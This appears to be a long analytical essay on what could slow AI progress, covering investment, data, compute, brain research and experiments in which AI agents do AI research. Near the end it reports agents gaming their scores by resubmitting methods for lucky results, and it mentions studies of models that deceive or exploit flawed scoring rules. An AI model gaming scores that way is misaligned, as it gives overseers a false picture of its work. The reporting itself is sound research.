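The nearest limit is the companies' own income. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on their accounts, the four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in. In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion left over. To keep increasing their spending at this rate, they have to borrow or sell shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four and Oracle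 issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 12% of its market value in the first session after its latest results.

The size of the economy is a more distant limit. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and the four companies' 2026 spending is about 0.6% of that. The table shows how long spending would take to grow from $730 billion to a given share of today's output. The 80% growth rate is close to the recent pace, and 37% is the rate at which spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027.

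| Share of world output | Yearly spending | Years at 80% growth | Years at 37% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 4.8 | 8.9 |

These rough figures leave out SpaceX, Oracle and all Chinese companies but include Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the recent pace can hardly last beyond about 2030. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to railways, and at 5% of output these four companies would account for a fifth of that investment. The first row matches what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects. Wachter quotes him as envisioning "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

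Economic growth would loosen this limit on spending, and AI might provide that growth. Wachter infers from current investment that investors expect productivity to rise about 2.7-fold in the near term, assuming they expect only to break even. If they are wrong, investment could stop long before it reaches 5% of output. Investment in AI research also cannot keep outgrowing the economy that funds it, a more gradual problem that Cunningham and colleagues call "running out of GDP".

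### Data, and tasks that are hard to check

The largest source of training data has been text from the web, which grows slowly. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available for training.

Much of that text is of poor quality, and models need more and more data. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10^27 calculations could use 400 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, so 80 trillion good tokens would be enough. Under the standard scaling rule, data needs grow with the square root of compute, so a model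 trained with ten times the compute would need about 250 trillion different tokens, more than the whole archive held.

Models can produce their own training material when a computer can check the answers. A model writes thousands of mathematics problems and tries to solve them, a program discards the wrong solutions, and the rest become training data for the next model. This works because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Models can also generate training data from simulated tasks with a built-in score. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess in four hours by playing games in which the rules determined the winner.

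No program can decide whether a research plan is promising or a company is being run well. A model that grades its own answers to such questions will probably miss the errors it made in writing them, and the real outcome may not be known for years.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the case that a shortage of data will slow AI self-improvement. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research depends on skills such as choosing experiments, coordinating many projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to train on it would fail. Such delays could together add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds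 practice environments for AI developers, says that good environments need scarce human experts and that rushing the work only produces "slop".

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replies that AI may come to need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's self-driving cars needed. AI systems could develop a similarly efficient way of learning in digital environments, then use it to learn other skills from a few real examples. He also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data.

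The teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone will soon discover how it works. Those 20 hours also follow about 17 years of seeing and moving about. Reed's argument implies only a delay of months or years rather than a permanent obstacle, so it is most convincing against forecasts in which AI goes from automating its own research to transforming the world in less than a year.

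### If compute growth slowed

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

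Their model assumes that time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If γ (gamma) is the elasticity of time horizon to training compute, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

For algorithmic efficiency they use the Jones equation, with experimental compute in place of researchers. After a short adjustment, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, the equation becomes

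growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of time horizon, and the doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

A test of whether γ is constant compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales the results lay close to straight lines with similar slopes, although the lines flattened slightly at the top.

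They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. Reaching 80% success on those tasks would take seven years longer than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, a compute slowdown would cause even longer delays, and even week-long tasks at 50% success would arrive seven years late instead of two.

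The model isn't evidence against a software-driven explosion, because it assumes that more researchers, human or artificial, cannot speed up algorithmic progress. The past data also give the model little support, since any two quantities that grow exponentially look proportional. Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast only slightly, and halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45%.

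Later results suggest that the rule is too rigid. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an *Economist* article from June 2026 carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's models went from handling tasks of just under an hour in early 2025 to handling tasks longer than a working day. That is at least three doublings in about 16 months, or little more than five months each. Global additions of compute had not sped up, but Anthropic's own compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, so the comparison does not show that better algorithms caused the gains.

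### Better algorithms and faster factories

The main reply to all these limits is that developers can do more with the hardware they have. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours. In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a chatbot of about the same ability on eight chips in three hours, using 224 times fewer chip-hours. Newer chips account for part of the reduction, and better methods for the rest.

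*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the combined size of such gains. In 2024 and 2025, American spending on AI compute grew over 140% a year, raw computing capacity over 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output over 2,000%. Output therefore grew about sevenfold a year relative to capacity. The quality adjustment relies partly on how fast prices fall for a fixed level of performance, so some of the measured growth reflects cheaper access to existing capabilities rather than better models. The sevenfold figure is strong evidence that developers need less hardware to repeat an old result, but much weaker evidence that they could reach new results without more hardware.

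Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the need for compute-heavy experiments may well not hold back a software-driven intelligence explosion, though that depends on whether research labour can substitute for compute. AI already saves some compute. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, saved 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide and made training its Gemini model 1% faster. These gains are too small to make up for a compute shortage, but they didn't require a new chip factory.

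AI might also speed up hardware production. It could help design chips and plan construction sites, and robots could do some of the building. A January 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research so much that remaining bottlenecks are "soon overcome".

It seems plausible that AI could quickly remove bottlenecks in software, but less so in factories. TSMC's plant in Arizona is expected to take about three years to build, and ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Even if AI cut the time for design and permitting to zero, those waits would remain until someone also automated construction and machine-making. Chip research has earned high returns for decades, so a feedback loop through hardware could be strong, but each round would take years, at least at first.

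Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown center, points out that chips serving paying customers are not available for research. A popular model therefore slows the development of its successor in the short run, although its revenue pays for more chips later.

### Ceilings and speed limits

Most of these constraints limit how fast AI can improve. Waiting for factories, power stations and permits delays the next increase in compute but does not prevent it. A cap on spending would also slow growth without stopping it. Google expects its servers to last six years, so a company with a constant budget would eventually buy only replacements. Each replacement would be more powerful than the server it replaced, so compute would keep growing at the rate at which chips improve per dollar, which is far slower than the recent growth in compute.

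A fixed stock of compute could cap AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In their extreme case, capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and further gains in efficiency add nothing. With compute at 100, the ceiling is 10,000. If real algorithms behave even partly like this, an explosion in software alone would stall until compute increased.

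The supply of human text limits only models that learn from nothing else. In mathematics and programming, models can get past this limit by practicing on problems whose answers can be checked. In other fields, they can learn from real-world results, as people do, but those results can take years, as in a five-year drug trial.

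## Brain research and the difficulty of understanding intelligence

The best-known argument from neuroscience against a near Singularity came from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, they accepted that a singularity might happen one day. But they thought that people would first have to understand how the brain produces thought, and that this would take much longer than Kurzweil predicted. Allen knew the field fairly well, having founded a brain research institute in Seattle in 2003.

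### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argue that a faster computer only runs existing programs faster, so human-level AI also needs much better programs. Their argument depends on the premise that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post on the dispute. They believed science had barely begun to provide that understanding.

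According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

They doubted the first route because of the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces a passage in which they write that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, and the more often they have to revise their understanding. They did not expect this to last forever, because a brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical laws. Until then, progress would depend on powerful new theories, which arrive irregularly. One past example is the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active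 together.

They used a bird to illustrate the problem with copying the brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as saying that to simulate flight in software, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient". A programmer would also need to know how the muscles, feathers and nerves work together in moving air. Similarly, a perfect scan of a brain would show which neurons are connected, but not what each one does with the signals it receives.

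As for building a mind from scratch, they thought AI research was progressing too slowly and would meet a complexity brake of its own.

In the Jones model, the brake means that β is high in brain science, though more researchers could make up for that. IEEE Spectrum's *The consciousness conundrum* notes that the Society for Neuroscience began with 500 members, and it now has tens of thousands. If understanding still advanced slowly despite this growth, the brake would be a plausible explanation, but Allen and Greaves offered no measure of understanding, a complaint AI Impacts also makes. Slow progress toward a distant goal could mean that the goal is 30 years away or 300.

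### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine within days. He responded to the objection that his law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics by arguing that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the combined effect of many unpredictable events. The pressure of a gas is easy to calculate even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison makes his law seem more reliable than it is, because the law rests on a handful of technologies rather than an astronomical number of molecules.

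Kurzweil had a better answer on software. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had calculated that a standard planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold improvement, faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, so software can improve even faster than hardware. But programmers already knew how to solve that problem in 1988, if slowly, while Allen and Greaves were worried about abilities that no program had at any speed.

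Kurzweil's main argument was that the genome holds too little information to specify a unique design for every circuit in the brain. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and experience had individually refined every circuit, which Kurzweil took to mean that each one is unique. He called this impossible because such a design would require hundreds of trillions of bytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or roughly 800 million bytes. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate that compression would reduce this to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code.

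The figure of hundreds of trillions of bytes is about right for a plain list of the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so recording where 100 trillion connections lead takes about 460 trillion bytes. That is more than half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome, so the genome cannot contain such a list. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil concludes that the genome specifies processes that begin with considerable randomness and then organize themselves.

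The biologist PZ Myers calls Ray Kurzweil's whole premise false. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he describes the genome as a collection of molecular tools that let cells respond to their surroundings. The brain develops through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these. In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), he argues that the interactions add information at every stage.

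Kurzweil and Myers mean different things by complexity. Kurzweil is right in the narrow sense that mathematicians use when they measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that measure, a newborn's brain is no more complex than the genome, the laws of physics, the conditions in the womb and chance combined. Chance may contribute many bytes, but an engineer would not need to reproduce random details that do not affect how the brain works.

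Kurzweil is wrong to infer that the brain must be easy to work out. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as saying the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". The Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure, comes from repeating the formula z² + c, yet someone who had seen only the picture might never guess the formula. The genome is also a program that runs only on living cells. To run it on a computer, programmers would have to simulate what its proteins do. Biologists spent about 50 years trying to predict the shape of a single protein from its sequence before DeepMind's AlphaFold largely succeeded in 2020, and DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had already measured. Kurzweil accepts that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone.

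The size of the genome also does not limit the complexity of an adult brain. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues used the sizes of connections in a rat's brain to estimate that each can store about 4.7 bits. If human connections are similar, 100 trillion of them could hold about 59 trillion bytes, over a million times Kurzweil's estimate for the compressed genome. Any information beyond what is inherited has to come from experience or chance. Kurzweil replied that AI systems learn too.

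Language models have since supported his argument. The core of Karpathy's program nanoGPT is about 600 lines of code, and it can train a model with 124 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, that matches the smallest version of GPT-2. Nobody had to write down the model's knowledge. Myers also has a point, because reading the 600 lines doesn't reveal how the trained model produces its answers.

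Kurzweil also argued that the brain is highly repetitive, with around a billion similar pattern recognizers in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The evidence supports him on the cerebellum, which holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, most of them of one type. The cortex, which matters more for reasoning, is less uniform. UHN Research's *Snowflakes All the Way Down* (2021) reports that pyramidal neurons, one of the cortex's most common cell types, differ remarkably from one another in living human tissue. The Scientist's *Advancing Techniques Reveal the Brain’s Impressive Diversity* even suggests that there may be almost as many types of neuron as neurons. The number of types depends on how finely one divides them. Biologists who sorted the 139,255 neurons of a fruit fly found about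 8,500 types, or roughly 16 neurons per type. Neurons do repeat, then, but an engineer would still have to understand thousands of types.

### Forty years of wiring diagrams

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the premise that anyone has to understand the brain. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially, so engineers could eventually scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer model without knowing why it worked. Chalmers relied on the same approach, called whole-brain emulation. Biologists have since mapped all or part of several nervous systems, neuron by neuron, by cutting the tissue into very thin slices and photographing each one through an electron microscope.

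| What researchers mapped | Published | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | roughly 7,000 |
| Fruit-fly larva's brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult fruit fly's brain | 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 84,000 | 523 million |

The mouse map is a remarkable achievement. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said it was useless to ask for such things as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. More than 150 scientists worked on the map, and the US government's intelligence research agency put about $100 million into the programme, which began in 2016. Before slicing the tissue, the scientists recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. But the sample is only about one five-hundredth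 of a mouse's brain, and people have checked and corrected only a small fraction of its neurons by hand.

Software traced most of the adult fly's neurons, but people needed an estimated 33 person-years to correct its mistakes. At the same rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 17,000 person-years and a human brain about 20 million. Better software will presumably reduce this work a great deal. If so, AI that owes little to modern brain research will have helped to map the brain, the reverse of what Allen and Greaves expected.

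The worm is the longest-running test of Cannon's claim. Its wiring diagram has been available for 40 years, but nobody has used it to build a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows where neurons touch, but not how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, or how chemicals drifting through the body change the behaviour of whole circuits. Allen and Greaves used the example of a bird to describe this gap.

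Work on the fly has been more encouraging. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simulation of the whole adult brain, based on its wiring and the likely chemical messenger of each neuron. The model treats every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold. Even so, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which trigger feeding. A wiring diagram can evidently reveal a good deal about how a circuit works, at least for fairly direct reactions. The model does not learn, and it has no hormones or body. Other researchers have begun to connect simulated neurons to simulated bodies, because a fly's movements also depend on its legs and the ground beneath them.

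In FMAI Hub's *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*, Jeff Lichtman, who co-led the mapping of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, says that such mapping generates hypotheses but does not test them. To test one, an experimenter has to switch some neurons on or off and see what happens.

### The Human Brain Project and the price of emulation

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union made his Human Brain Project one of its flagship research programmes in 2013, with an announced budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott it the following year, partly because they thought a full simulation was premature. After a critical review, the project replaced its leadership and turned to brain atlases, databases and computing tools. It ended in September 2023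 after spending about €607 million, without having simulated a human brain. The failure of one badly managed project does not show that emulation is impossible, but the critics were right that neuroscientists did not know enough to attempt it.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain. In their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain as a network of simple firing neurons would need about 10^18 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2022. If the details of each cell's electrical activity matter, their estimate rises to 10^22, which remains far out of reach. In 2025, researchers in Japan and the United States used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. They generated most of the wiring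 from statistics about typical mice, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse cortex. The simulation shows that existing hardware can run a model of this size, but it does not reproduce the cortex of any particular mouse.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, judges an emulation by its recordings of the brain's activity, its map of the brain's structure, and the model that combines them. Mapping has become much cheaper, falling from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse's brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall another thousandfold for a human map to cost about as much as a large data centre.

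Recording is harder to scale up, because no instrument can follow every neuron in a mammal's brain at once. The recordings would also vary. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman told IEEE Spectrum that a brain never responds to the same input with quite the same signals twice. Some of that variation is probably noise that an emulation could ignore, but identifying that noise requires some understanding of how the brain works.

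### What happened when neuroscientists studied a microchip

Even if brain maps and recordings become cheap, researchers will still have to interpret them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the usual methods can do this by applying them to the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. Engineers know exactly how it works, so Jonas and Kording could compare each method's results with the right answer.

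The chip has 3,510 transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out its complete wiring, which made it possible to simulate every transistor and record everything it did. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

They began with a method from studies of brain damage, disabling one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 all three games failed to start. Some of the remaining transistors were essential to only one game. Each of these performs a tiny step of general-purpose logic that the game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the ones essential to Donkey Kong were "Donkey Kong transistors".

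Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although none of them represents brightness. A statistical search for common patterns found the chip's clock signal, which is a real feature of its design. But none of the methods revealed what an engineer would consider the basic explanation, that the chip fetches instructions one by one, keeps numbers in registers and combines them in an arithmetic unit.

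Unlike a microchip, a brain tolerates the loss of single cells, and evolution may have given its regions clearer roles than any one transistor has. Three games were also a very small sample of behaviour. In most other respects the chip was easier to study, with far fewer parts, perfect data and experiments that gave the same result every time. The study is good evidence that better measurements will not by themselves produce a theory, as Allen and Greaves had argued.

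It also provides some support for Cannon. The enthusiasts built their simulation from photographs of the wiring, and it runs the games. Copying the wiring worked because engineers already knew how a transistor behaves. Allen and Greaves thought this kind of knowledge was missing for neurons, though Shiu's fly model shows that a rough approximation can sometimes be enough.

### Language models without a theory of the brain

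Fifteen years after the exchange, Allen and Greaves seem largely right about brain science. Researchers have far better maps and recordings of the brain than in 2011, but no accepted theory of how the cortex produces thought. Scientists at the Allen Institute, which Allen founded, still consider the usual comparisons of the brain to a computer, a telephone switchboard or a city very imperfect.

Their premise that AI would have to wait for such a theory has fared much worse. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token in a huge amount of text and adjusting its parameters after each error. They don't need a theory of how people understand a sentence to do this. The resulting models write working software, solve hard mathematics problems and hold conversations on almost any subject. Developers got there by the third route, building from scratch, which Allen and Greaves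 had considered and thought too slow.

Their bird example can also be used against them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic who lists the differences between birds and early flying machines. Birds flap, while the machines have fixed wings and propellers, and a diagram of bones and muscles may be too coarse to explain how a bird stays up. These points were true, but the Wright brothers still flew in 1903. They did need some theory, and in 1901 they tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel to measure the lift each produced. Language-model developers have relied on similar measurements, such as the scaling rules that predict a larger model's errors from those of smaller ones. In both cases, engineers could manage without understanding the animal as long as they understood the machine they were building.

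In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues call neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI. The artificial neuron of 1943 was a simplified model of a real one, and the first networks that recognized images well took their layered design from 1950s and 1960s studies of the visual cortex. Both borrowed loosely from early discoveries, which fell well short of the detailed understanding that Allen and Greaves had in mind. The Transformer owed even less to the brain. Its designers wanted a network that translated well and could train quickly on parallel chips.

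Zador and colleagues are more persuasive about what AI still lacks. They propose an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal must move about and cope with the world as well as a real one. They argue that language and chess are recent human specialities, while the abilities people share with other animals took more than 500 million years to evolve. If general intelligence depends on those older abilities, rapid progress with text may be a poor measure of how far AI still has to go.

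Critics often name two further gaps, the first of which is learning from few examples. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because children also learn by seeing and touching things, and the models learn far more subjects and languages than any child does. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, as OpenAI demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020, so the large gap is in the initial training. Reed and Davidson both accept that this gap still exists, though they disagree about how much a shortage of data will delay AI.

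The other gap is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills on the job. A person's brain changes as they work, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, partly because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Developers therefore store an AI agent's experience outside the model. *The oldest architecture in computing* (2026), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, describes how a product called Kiro Crew saves memories in text files and databases that users can read and edit. The product keeps recent memories in full, compresses older ones and deletes those that seem insignificant, which the post compares to the way the brain consolidates memories and forgets.

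The post describes the company's own product and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works. It does show that in September 2026 a large developer was still handling long-term memory with files. Notes like these should work well for facts, such as which customer wants invoices on Fridays. They seem less suited to skills that improve with practice, since an agent that reads about its past mistakes still has the same underlying model. Allen and Greaves could reasonably argue that closing this gap may still require brain research. So far, though, developers have built substitutes for human memory without a neuroscientific explanation of how it works.

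## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Walsh objected in 2016 that people, not AI systems, did the work of improving AI. Researchers can now test how much of that work AI systems can do, which depends heavily on the kind of task.

In experiments published in August 2026, AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 outscored experienced researchers' ideas on tasks with an automatic score, but had both of their papers rejected when they worked on open research questions. An AI agent is a model that can run programs and work through many steps on its own. If its task is to make a piece of code run faster, it can time the code after each change and try again. An open question has no such score, so someone has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them, and when to give up on an approach.

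### Tasks with an automatic score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new version of Claude, its family of AI models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

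A 52-fold speed-up means that about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Code that an AI company has already tuned presumably contains far less waste, and AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Google's Gemini by only 1%. Anthropic itself warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all start from the same code. The human figure is harder to interpret, because it gives the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, not the speed-up that person could achieve in a week.

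In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic also gave agents a problem with more room for ideas, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute. If the two researchers kept normal hours, the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours in total. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

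Anthropic calls this project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the scored tasks. That classification seems better, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents could check every idea against that rule.

A larger Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had AI agents do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The study covered ten common faults, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and making claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method,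 spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one chip, and received a score. It then posted the result where the others could read it and tried again.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test, for example, closes half of the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests in a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not win by improving the result on one test and ignoring the rest. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

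The best methods closed between 26% (for giving in to users) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a scoring rule) of the gap. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. But the researchers could not see their results and try again. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and researchers who had seen that result would surely have changed their methods. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

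They also point out that the agents' figure is exaggerated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would typically be about 8 points too high. The difference looks larger in Anthropic's summary of the study, where the agents' methods closed 85% of the deception gap and the researchers' ideas closed 20%. The 20% appears to be an average over all the human ideas, since at least one of them closed about half of the gap.

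Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they did not. This is weaker evidence against human guidance than it sounds, because all of the runs began with a survey of human research. Of the agents' methods for addressing the fault of giving in to users, 98% followed a single published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in one run, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

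One part of the study came close to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, this work made the model safer rather than more capable, and the score covered only the study's ten faults.

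AI agents judged by a score may also cheat to raise it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

The method also depends on quick tests. With five agents and half-hour training runs, the training for 150 attempts takes about 15 hours. Some faults may only show up when a model works for days, and if each test took three days, the same 150 attempts would take three months. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to slow down for this reason. Slow tests would also hold back agents in other kinds of AI research.

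### Two unpublished papers

Some teams have tested AI systems on open-ended research by submitting machine-written papers to conferences. This is a poor test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

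Kirgis and colleagues found a better method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers. The question in one was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other called for an alarm that works without anyone checking predictions against the truth, and warns when a model that makes predictions from tabular data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Claude Opus 4.8, further credit for GPU experiments, and full web access. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

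The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, so engineering was not the problem. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this beforehand wrongly expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas.

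The trouble began when tests of those hypotheses gave bad results. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed course again. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model were useless for such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts do not show that something is impossible. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

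AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer accepted none of the drafts in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but less interesting. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The agents also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

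Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in case the software around Claude was at fault. This agent found a better data set of changes that had really occurred, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

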